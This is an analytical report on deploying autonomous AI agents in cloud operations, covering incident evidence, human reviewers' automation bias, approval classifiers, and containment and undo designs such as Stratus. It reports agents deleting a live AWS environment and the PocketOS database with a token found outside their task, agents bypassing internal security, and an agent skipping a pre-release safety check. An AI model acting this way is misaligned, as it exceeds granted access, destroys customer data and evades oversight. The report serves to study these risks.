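There is much less evidence about changes that agents carried out themselves. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) noted that when Datadog presented its latest agents in June, nobody outside the company had data on the quality of their fixes or on how often they completed remediation without human help. Much of the system was still in preview. The article cites a survey by the research firm Omdia in which 86% of respondents were comfortable with AI making low-risk configuration changes autonomously. This is some indication of demand, but not of reliability, because people can be comfortable with an agent whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

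Takayama's successful repair is a documented change to a real cloud account, but it was a single attempt at a prepared fault, and a person approved the change. It shows that the mechanism works, but not how often the agent would choose the right change.

Even a well-measured success rate can go out of date when the agent is updated. Datadog reports that, during development of Bits Investigation, improvements in one area could quietly make the agent worse in another. At one point the agent's overall quality had shifted and the company had no reliable way to detect it. Datadog then built a platform that replays past production incidents to test each version on the same cases. A customer who tried an agent for a month and then received an update would be relying on results from the earlier version.

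Datadog (2026) says Scout 1.0, its specialized model, now powers Bits Investigation but is still in preview. EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%* (2026) reports that the average investigation now costs a tenth of what it did when the product launched, which could let Bits AI examine more alerts. This may uncover more real problems, but most of the additional alerts could be false alarms. An agent that mistakes 2% of false alarms for real faults would make two such mistakes a day if it examined 100 false alarms daily, and 20 if it examined 1,000. Those 20 mistakes would produce 20 misleading reports, and could also lead to 20 needless changes if the agent can act without approval.

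### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

The best-known accidents with AI agents on live systems involve coding agents that had operational permissions, not products made for AIOps. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

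An environment is the set of machines, settings and data stores that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a normal way to fix a test system, and is often quicker than finding the fault. Doing this to a live service cuts customers off until the new environment works.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected because someone had misconfigured a role. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and stressed that the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. The newspaper also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denied that this one had affected AWS.

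AWS then introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to production. This form of human approval would have had a good chance of working here, because a colleague reviewing a proposal to delete the environment of a running service would probably have objected. Peer review is better suited to rare, drastic changes like this one than to thousands of routine ones, such as the DNS updates behind the DynamoDB outage.

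### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when its credentials didn't work. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. Looking for a way to do so, it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens of this type were not limited to one purpose, so it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single command. The volume turned out to hold both the production data and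 its backups, so both were deleted.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This fits the events, but a model generates such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what led to the action.

PocketOS's most recent backup elsewhere was three months old. Crane and his customers began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then said the company had restored the data from its disaster backups. Railway said the agent had used a token with full permissions on an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway's other ways of deleting a volume had a delay during which the customer could change their mind. The company added the delay to the older interface.

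The permanent loss that Crane first reported did not happen, but only because Railway had copies that PocketOS could not reach and the agent could not delete. The rental companies had to work without their recent bookings until the data was restored.

### Whether it was user error

Each accident seems to have required both user error and AI error, although Amazon's reply treats them as alternatives. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and the broad role would have caused no harm that day if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair, just as it presumably had caused none before.

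Amazon is right that better access control protects against people and agents alike. No technical control would have stopped an engineer with the same permissions from deleting the Cost Explorer environment, or a PocketOS employee who found the token from sending the same command to Railway. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, made a similar mistake and deleted data on the main production database server, thinking it was a standby copy. The company lost about six hours of data.

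A person would have been less likely to make the same choices. An engineer working on a service that customers use would know that deleting its environment takes it offline, and would normally try something smaller first. At PocketOS, the failed password in a test environment was not an emergency. Most people would have asked a colleague for the right credentials instead of searching other files for a token, using it for something it was not meant for and deleting a volume without checking what was on it. The GitLab engineer mistook which machine he was on, while the PocketOS agent took several steps in a row that each called for a check.

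This is a judgment about typical behavior, and some engineers would have done the same under pressure. But it matters for permissions, because companies often give staff broader access than they need and rely on their caution as an unwritten part of the safeguard. An agent that is given an engineer's role gets the same access without that caution.

AWS seems to accept this distinction in practice. Since August, its DevOps Agent has refused to delete a database even when an operator with permission to delete it approves, so the operator has to do it personally. The rule would serve little purpose if an agent with a person's permissions were no riskier than the person. It would have blocked what Kiro did, although AWS has not presented it as a response to that outage.

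Agents also act faster than people. A person deleting a series of resources by hand may notice something odd after the first, but at PocketOS a single command did the damage before anyone could step in. Delta Air Lines has built a switch that blocks an agent's traffic within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat. That could limit the damage from an agent that keeps making bad changes, but it would probably come too late to stop a single deletion.

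The dedicated products' approval settings would also have been of limited use at PocketOS, because they govern what an agent does through its own account and tools. An agent that reads code and configuration to diagnose failures may well find a token in a file, which would give it access outside those settings. Unlike the agents in SRE-Marathon, the PocketOS agent had general tools that could read stored credentials, and it used them.

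### Why none of this gives a failure rate

Calculating how often agents do harm requires the number of harmful changes and the total number of changes. The two accidents are only a small part of the first number. Two accidents would be one in 50,000 changes if agents had made 100,000 changes to live systems in the same months, and one in 50 million if they had made 100 million. There were probably other accidents that did not become public. The Kiro outage became public because people inside Amazon spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS deletion because the founder of a small company wrote about it.

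Vendors' success rates don't show how much an agent helped or what harm it did. If an agent resolves 900 of 1,000 incidents, its success rate is 90% whether it gave up on the other 100 and called an engineer or made those outages worse. The 900 may also include failures that would have ended without the agent and incidents that it resolved only after several needless changes.

Operators also choose where agents may act alone. If they follow Microsoft's advice, they start with the actions they have always approved, which are mostly the easy ones. Suppose an agent handles 99% of routine incidents correctly and 40% of unusual ones. If it acts alone only on routine incidents, its published success rate will be 99%. If the operator then lets it act alone on all incidents, and one in ten is unusual, the success rate falls only to 93%, but failures per 1,000 incidents rise from 10 to 69.

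A fair comparison would need the same figures for people. An agent that harms the service in one change out of 500 may be better or worse than the engineers it replaces. The database deletions at GitLab, by a person, and at PocketOS, by an agent, are single incidents that don't show how often either makes such errors.

Some of the necessary records already exist inside companies. Datadog keeps a history of every action its agent takes, with the investigation behind it, the rule that allowed it and the person who started it. AWS logs each approved change under the name of the person who approved it. An operator could draw a random sample from such a log and have engineers check what each change did to the service, including changes nobody complained about. The resulting rate would apply only to that company's systems and that version of the agent.

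## How well people review and take over from automation

Removing human approval makes an agent less safe only to the extent that reviewers were blocking harmful changes. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who blocked nine in ten harmful changes lowered an agent's monthly chance of doing harm from 78% to 14%. A reviewer who blocked one in ten would lower it only to 74%, and the approval step would do little except delay repairs. Most of the evidence on how good reviewers are comes from hospitals, laboratories and coding tools, not from engineers who supervise SRE agents.

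### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, is the best-known argument that people supervise machines badly. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

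Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from using. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a machine do it, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

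An operator who takes over from automation also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

Watching an automated system is no easier, because laboratory studies had found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls monitoring an impossible task when a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator. The operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

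Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by small studies of its time, and some parts apply to SRE agents more than others. The half-hour limit on attention matters less, because a reviewer answers separate requests instead of watching a screen where little happens. The loss of practice matters more. If a team of ten engineers has 100 incidents a month, each engineer handles ten. If an agent resolves 90 of them, each engineer handles only one, which the agent couldn't solve. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The engineers who now review agents' repairs mostly learned the work by making such repairs themselves.

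Automation can also hide a fault until it is too large to control. For example, a program that adds servers whenever a service slows down can conceal a memory leak for weeks.

She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies for finding one. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the largest investment in training. Cloud operators are better placed to provide this training than most plants were, because they can inject faults into a copy of a service, as SREGym does for agents, and let engineers practise on it.

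### Responses to alarms that are often false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people who sort them. Its 52 participants, recruited at a university through computing mailing lists, an IT security office and two security courses, played junior security analysts. Each alarm reported that one user had logged in from two distant cities a short time apart. Participants had a guide to typical travel times and decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. Nobody told participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

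| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop from 80% to 33% came from the second group seeing so few real alarms, rather than from worse judgment. The first group passed on about 21% of its false alarms. If the second group had judged each alarm equally well, only about 39% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The clearest effect on the participants was that they worked more slowly.

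The experiment lasted an hour, and even its worse condition was mild compared with the cloud services described earlier, where one incident can come with thousands of alerts. An earlier experiment with phishing emails did find that people detected fewer real threats, but only when 99% of the cases were harmless.

In other laboratory studies, people who are told that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time respond to roughly that share of alarms. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are real misses about three quarters of the real failures. When people can check whether an alarm is real, they check more often and respond later.

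Nurses are a closer comparison to on-call engineers because they respond to alarms for years and the alarms concern real patients. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The researchers also measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

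In the ward's raw figures, the delay arose among the slower responses. The median response time fell slightly, from 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30 needless alarms to 8.3 minutes after 80 or more, but the time by which nurses had responded to three quarters of the alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. An engineer's average response time could hide the same pattern.

Bonafide and colleagues didn't measure workload, and a patient with many alarms may also keep a nurse busier. More reassuringly, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses in another study took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but under one minute when the alarm mattered. They probably knew from the patient's condition which alarms to take seriously. An engineer can do this only if the alert contains enough information to tell a real failure from noise, which many of Huawei's alerts lacked.

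Research on drivers is just as mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. In some of the earlier simulator studies it reviews, drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while other studies found no difference. In one, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system relied on it less, so they were less affected when it missed a hazard.

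### Accepting wrong advice

People who approve an agent's repairs are prone to a different error, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. They may overlook a problem because the system reported none, or act on wrong advice. In a 2010 review of research, mostly on cockpits and control rooms, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

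In experiments, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and the option to ask an AI chatbot (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). They call uncritical acceptance of its answers "cognitive surrender". According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants opened the chat in more than half of the trials, and those who did followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Participants answered 46% of the problems correctly without the chatbot, 71% with it when its advice was correct, and 31% when its advice was wrong.

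On these figures, the chatbot would improve people's answers overall if it was right more than 38% of the time. This is encouraging for engineers who use an agent to help with a diagnosis. But a reviewer's job is to catch the agent's mistakes, and when the chatbot was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. They also became more confident, even when the advice was wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a proposed repair also takes extra work, because the service is still broken and the engineer has to find another fix, while approving it usually takes one click.

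Much of the automation bias found in studies may arise because most participants had no stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks they knew nothing about. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none.

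Some people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. The 9% isn't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it appears to be a share of all trials, including those with correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. During an outage, a reviewer can also do harm this way, by refusing a good repair.

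Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower. No real patient was at risk, so the physicians may have checked less than usual. Still, they resembled engineers who review an SRE agent in that they knew the subject, had learned about the tool's weaknesses and were free to ignore it.

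### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents provide the largest record of how people respond to an agent's requests. Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August.

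A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects those ten and another 20 that are clumsy or unnecessary approves 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate, but will probably let all ten dangerous requests through. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

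Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This rate is close to that of the reviewer at the start of the section, who blocks one in ten, though the rate for production engineers could be quite different. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. A harmful repair that looks like an ordinary rollback would be harder to spot.

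The same experiment compared people with a classifier, a separate model that checks each command before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed (5%), a smaller share than they caught overall, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

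Anthropic sells Claude Code and had decided to let the classifier replace most prompts, so it had an interest in this result. Its evidence from real use is weaker because users choose their own mode, possibly according to the task. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

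The classifier also did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that including them made it worse at catching the actions it is meant to catch. This bears on human reviewers too, because an engineer typically reads the agent's explanation before approving a repair.

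When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual prompts. This shows that the same people review rare, substantial proposals more critically than frequent, small ones. They may reject a plan just because they don't like it, so the difference doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

Many users also remove the approval step themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Engineers at a company that requires approval of every small change may do the same. Microsoft advises automating the kinds of action that operators consistently approve, but operators who have stopped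 reading the requests also approve them consistently.

### Agents as first responders

In August 2026, two software engineers disagreed publicly about how far to remove people from incident response. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer every alert and page a person only for problems they can't solve. He is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

Tane argues that companies set alert thresholds high because each page may wake an engineer, and so they ignore weak signals such as a slight rise in response times. An agent could read the alerts without taking up engineers' attention, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty. Agents also write more and more of the code, so production changes faster than people can investigate what broke. In Tane's plan, the agent closes false alarms and records why, fixes what it can, and pages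 an engineer about the rest with the evidence it has gathered. Many fixes would be pull requests for the engineer to accept or reject.

The plan still has a human reviewer, but the reviewer sees a finished explanation and a yes-or-no question. People accept wrong advice most easily when it is presented this way.

Tane suggests a trial that any team can run. The team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access, and has it post its assessment before any engineer looks. Over two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers conclude anything the agent didn't. The trial is safe, but it favours the agent. If the alert fires ten times a day and 1% of the firings are real, an agent that always answered "false alarm" would be wrong about once in the two weeks. The engineers also read the agent's answer before forming their own, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. Having them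 write down their conclusions first would remove that problem, and including rarer alerts would make the test harder.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to adopt Tane's plan and expects agents to fix many failures. But he worries about complex incidents that an agent tries to handle and can't. In that scenario, the agent's repairs make the failure worse, and engineers get involved only when the agent pages them late or someone notices that things are going badly wrong. They then face a problem that was too hard for the agent, in a system the agent has altered, and may have to counteract the agent's continuing changes.

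He reasons that a controller has to be complex to cope with many different situations, and that people find a complex controller hard to predict when it fails. He adds that agents don't behave like colleagues. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security and finish their work. Those incidents support his claim that agents do things nobody expects, but they aren't examples of the late handover he predicts. Conventional automation has produced similar situations, though, and people had to step in to resolve 75% of the public incidents involving automation that Nash studied.

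### Whether agents recognize their limits

The two positions are compatible if Tane is right about most incidents and Hochstein is right about a few. Which position matters more depends on how often the agent detects that it can't handle a failure, and on how much damage it does when it fails to detect this.

Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year. An engineer restores service in 30 minutes, and the agent does it in ten when it succeeds. If the agent detects that it can't fix an incident, it pages an engineer at once and no time is lost. Otherwise, its failed attempt prolongs the outage. The table shows how much longer, on average, the failed attempts must make those outages before using the agent stops saving time overall.

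| Incidents the agent can solve | It never recognizes its limits | It recognizes them in 80% of the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| 600 of 1,000 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |

In the first row, the agent saves 900 × 20 = 18,000 minutes, and 100 late handovers cancel this saving if each adds 180 minutes. An agent that solves nine in ten incidents can therefore reduce total downtime even if it is quite bad at recognizing its limits. An agent that solves six in ten, which is within the range of the agents in the original SREGym study, must recognize its limits more reliably to reduce downtime.

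The calculation is generous to Tane because it counts every minute of outage equally. The failures that agents can't solve are likely to be large ones that affect many services, and a company might reasonably let a thousand small outages run slightly longer to avoid one that lasts a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent stops before it changes anything. An agent that stops only after five failed repairs has recognized its limits too late to prevent the situation Hochstein describes.

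There is little direct evidence on how well agents judge when to hand over to a person. SREGym and SRE-Marathon give no credit for a well-timed handover, so an agent loses nothing by attempting a repair instead. The agents' behaviour in these tests gives some support to Hochstein's view. On SREGym, Stratus tried more repairs after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one. The extra attempts sometimes worked, which makes it hard to say when an agent should stop, because persisting can also prolong an incident. On SRE-Marathon, one agent used nearly all its actions on faults it never repaired.

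Anthropic's internal log of mistakes by its coding agents records similar behaviour. When its login failed, one agent began searching files for other credentials instead of asking, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another agent retried after a pre-release safety check failed, using an option that skips the check. A third was asked to cancel a job and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Anthropic selected these cases to illustrate what its classifier should block, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The company says Claude also sometimes asks for direction after being blocked.

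In Anthropic's system, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and returns control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This final handover doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment, so it works even if the agent is confident in its actions. But the program counts only blocked actions, so an agent that kept making permitted but useless changes would never reach either limit.

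Claude also helps write the rules it uses to decide whether to page Anthropic's on-call engineers. For the first few days of a new service, Anthropic has it analyse the alerts and suggest new rules or changes to those that are too broad or too narrow. Whether an engineer takes over then depends partly on whether Claude predicted the kinds of failure that would need a person.

Even when the agent hands over promptly, its report may mislead the engineer. Tane expects the evidence it has assembled to save time, and this could shorten the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators needed to understand the state of the plant. But the agent hands over the incidents it failed to solve, so its diagnosis is much more likely to be wrong in these than in the incidents it handles overall. An engineer who has seen it succeed in nine cases out of ten will tend to trust its report as much as if the incident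 were an easy one. It would be safer for the engineer to start with the raw telemetry and a list of every change the agent made.

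## Limits, staged changes and undo in place of human approval

If reviewers miss many harmful changes, an operator can try to make such changes rarer or less damaging by other means. Engineers already do this for ordinary releases. Meta, for example, uses health checks and automatic rollbacks. For agents, engineers have proposed narrow permissions, checks by separate software, limits on the number of changes, trials on a small share of traffic, automatic undo and a stop switch.

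### Permissions and checks outside the agent

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how to confine an agent on Kubernetes even if an attacker controls everything it does. The agent has its own account, which covers only part of the cluster and is read-only by default. It can't read stored passwords, open a command line inside a running program or change permissions, because each of these could give it more access. Apart from looking up addresses, it can connect only to its language model and to a gateway that checks its requests. An agent confined like this could still find a token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, but it couldn't reach the cloud provider to use it.

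Kubernetes permissions are coarse. They can let an agent change the number of copies of a program, but they can't stop it from choosing zero. Podala Narasimha therefore adds rules that the cluster applies to every request before carrying it out. The example rules reject an agent's request to delete a program, reduce it to zero copies or change the cluster's own control programs. These rules work even if the agent bypasses the gateway. But they identify agents by account name, so they would not stop an agent using an engineer's token.

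Rules like these cover only the cases their author thought of. A ban on zero copies still allows one copy, which would fail at once in the ten-server example. The ban can also block a good repair, because stopping a program completely is sometimes right. GitHub's engineers did so on four saturated machines during the August outage. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unclear how often such rules would prevent harm or block a good repair.

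*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) restricts the agent further. The language model picks one of four types of action and names the target, but never writes a command. Ordinary code then checks whether the cluster has enough resources, whether too many other interventions are under way, and whether moving a program would leave too few copies running. If the proposal passes, the code saves the current state, changes only the named target, and reverses the change if a predefined condition occurs during an observation period.

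ARBITER was tested on a four-machine cluster with two kinds of bad release, five times each. A planner without a language model chose a rollback every time, while Kubernetes' usual autoscaler either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing. In another test, a live language model found the right service to repair in every run, but a person still had to approve its changes. The results are encouraging about the choice of repair, but the tests didn't examine whether the checks can replace human approval.

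Limiting an agent to approved types of action doesn't make it choose well among them. The agents in *SRE-Marathon* (2026) also used a set of controlled actions, and several still left users worse off than if they had done nothing.

Fixed checks also work only on requests with a defined structure, such as a program's name and a number of copies. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that no formal policy language exists for natural-language text, such as an agent's reason for a change. Current tools use another language model to judge such text, and its verdicts can vary.

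### Limits on the number of changes

Many small changes can do harm together even if each one passes its checks. Bilal and colleagues propose budgets for an agent's tool calls, the text it processes, the time it takes and the risk that a change breaks a rule. When a budget runs out, the agent has to stop and call a person. It also has to stop if a check fails, required evidence is missing or its observations keep contradicting one another. Every step has to count against the budgets, or an agent that kept submitting empty plans could run forever.

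Podala Narasimha similarly recommends limiting the rate of changes and adding a circuit breaker that stops the agent after failed repairs. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do but don't improve its decisions. The detector at the imaginary company sent about 14,400 false alarms and 90 true ones a day. If a program restarted a server after every alarm, a cap of six restarts an hour would cut the needless restarts to about 143 a day. But if the cap let alarms through at random, only about one of the 90 useful restarts would happen.

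A limit on lost capacity is often better than a limit on the number of actions, because the number of safe restarts depends on the load. Amazon chose a capacity limit for its load balancer failover.

A stop switch cuts off the agent's access when a person or a monitoring program detects trouble. It should work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by revoking its credentials. But stopping an agent halfway through a repair can do harm. If the agent has stopped a service to correct its settings, and someone uses the switch before the agent restarts it, the service stays down. The engineer then needs to know which steps the agent completed, or have a separate program that can reverse them.

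### Trials on a small share of traffic

An operator can limit the damage from a bad change by first applying it to a few machines. Suppose a service receives 800 requests a second and sends 1% of them, or eight a second, to machines with the change. If the change breaks 5% of requests, about 24 will fail in the first minute, which is easy to detect. If it breaks one request in 100,000, the first failure will appear after about three and a half hours on average.

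Some harmful changes would pass even a long trial. A setting that makes programs retry 30 times adds little load when applied to 1% of traffic, but could bring down the whole service at 100%. Other changes, such as restarting a database that every customer uses, can't be tried on a small share of traffic. Bilal and colleagues also warn that a system can break while a change is only partly in place, even if it would work once the change was complete, so the checks have to cover the intermediate stages as well as the result.

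They illustrate how to score such trials with an invented example of 20 harmful and 20 harmless changes, in which the monitor rolls back 18 of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones. In practice, most changes are probably harmless, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If 1% of 1,000 changes were harmful, this monitor would roll back nine harmful changes and 99 harmless ones. If 10% were harmful, it would roll back 90 of each.

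Withdrawing a good repair prolongs an outage, whereas a good release that is withdrawn is usually only delayed. For customers outside the trial, a ten-minute trial also delays the repair as much as a ten-minute wait for approval.

### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, is the most detailed work on undo for SRE agents. Its system, Stratus, which also took part in the SREGym tests, has four agents. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one plans and carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

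Stratus has to leave the system no worse than it found it, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. They measure how bad a failure is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. Each repair then follows the same steps:

1. Stratus records the state of the system and its severity.
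2. The repair agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other Stratus agent may change anything.
3. Stratus measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes can stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between plans then never exceeds its starting value, because reading changes nothing, Stratus keeps only plans that do not raise the severity, and undoing a plan restores the earlier value. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

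Three of their examples show how this works.

| Plan | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Stratus keeps the change |
| Stop a service, update it, start three copies | 15, 22, 11 | Stratus keeps the change |
| The same update with a faulty program version | 15, 24, 30 | Stratus undoes it, and the severity returns to 15 |

Stratus keeps a list of a plan's commands and the earlier state of whatever each one changed. To undo the plan, it works through the list backwards, restoring only the affected parts of the cluster. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy, because restoring an old specification usually brings back the old arrangement.

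Stratus refuses or replaces commands that it can't undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and it never deletes a whole section of the cluster. It also refuses chains of commands, because single commands are easier to check. Where Kubernetes allows it, Stratus previews a command's effect before running it.

Stratus treats the work as finished only when a separate set of checks confirms that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and the components are healthy. In one problem, every component looked healthy after the first repair, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so Stratus kept investigating. It found that a service was running the wrong program file and corrected it.

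### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Stratus on AIOpsLab and ITBench, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The full version returned the system to its original state before trying a new plan, up to nine times. The second retried from the state the last attempt had left, and the third made only one attempt.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
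|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little without undo. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse state, which made it harder to fix. On ITBench, undo made no difference. Restarts alone cleared the alerts in eight of its problems, a weakness Clark and colleagues also reported. Stratus often detected and corrected its other mistakes on the next attempt.

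The AIOpsLab result is therefore the main evidence that undo helps an agent succeed, and it comes from only 13 problems and a model that is now old. Clark and colleagues later ran Stratus with newer models but did not test it without undo. Claude Code, which lacks Stratus's no-regression rule, mitigated almost as many failures as Stratus with the same model in their tests without noise, and more in their tests with noise. Stronger models may depend less on built-in undo to find a repair.

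They could still need it for safety. Chen and colleagues counted how many failures each version repaired, but not how often it left the system worse than before. They rely on the proof for that.

### Where the no-regression rule falls short

The proof covers severity between plans, but customers are also affected while a plan is running. In the example with the faulty version, severity doubles from 15 to 30 before the undo agent acts. On AIOpsLab, Stratus retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems, and each failed attempt could have disrupted the service again.

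The severity score also doesn't measure some kinds of harm. In the forged-log attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the score would fall once the attacker's requests stopped, and Stratus would keep the insecure version the attacker had suggested. Stratus could also keep a repair that deleted old customer records if the deletion set off no alert.

Undoing a change can restore every setting and still leave the service down if the overload has become metastable, meaning that it sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to exactly undo changes to data inside applications and effects outside the system.

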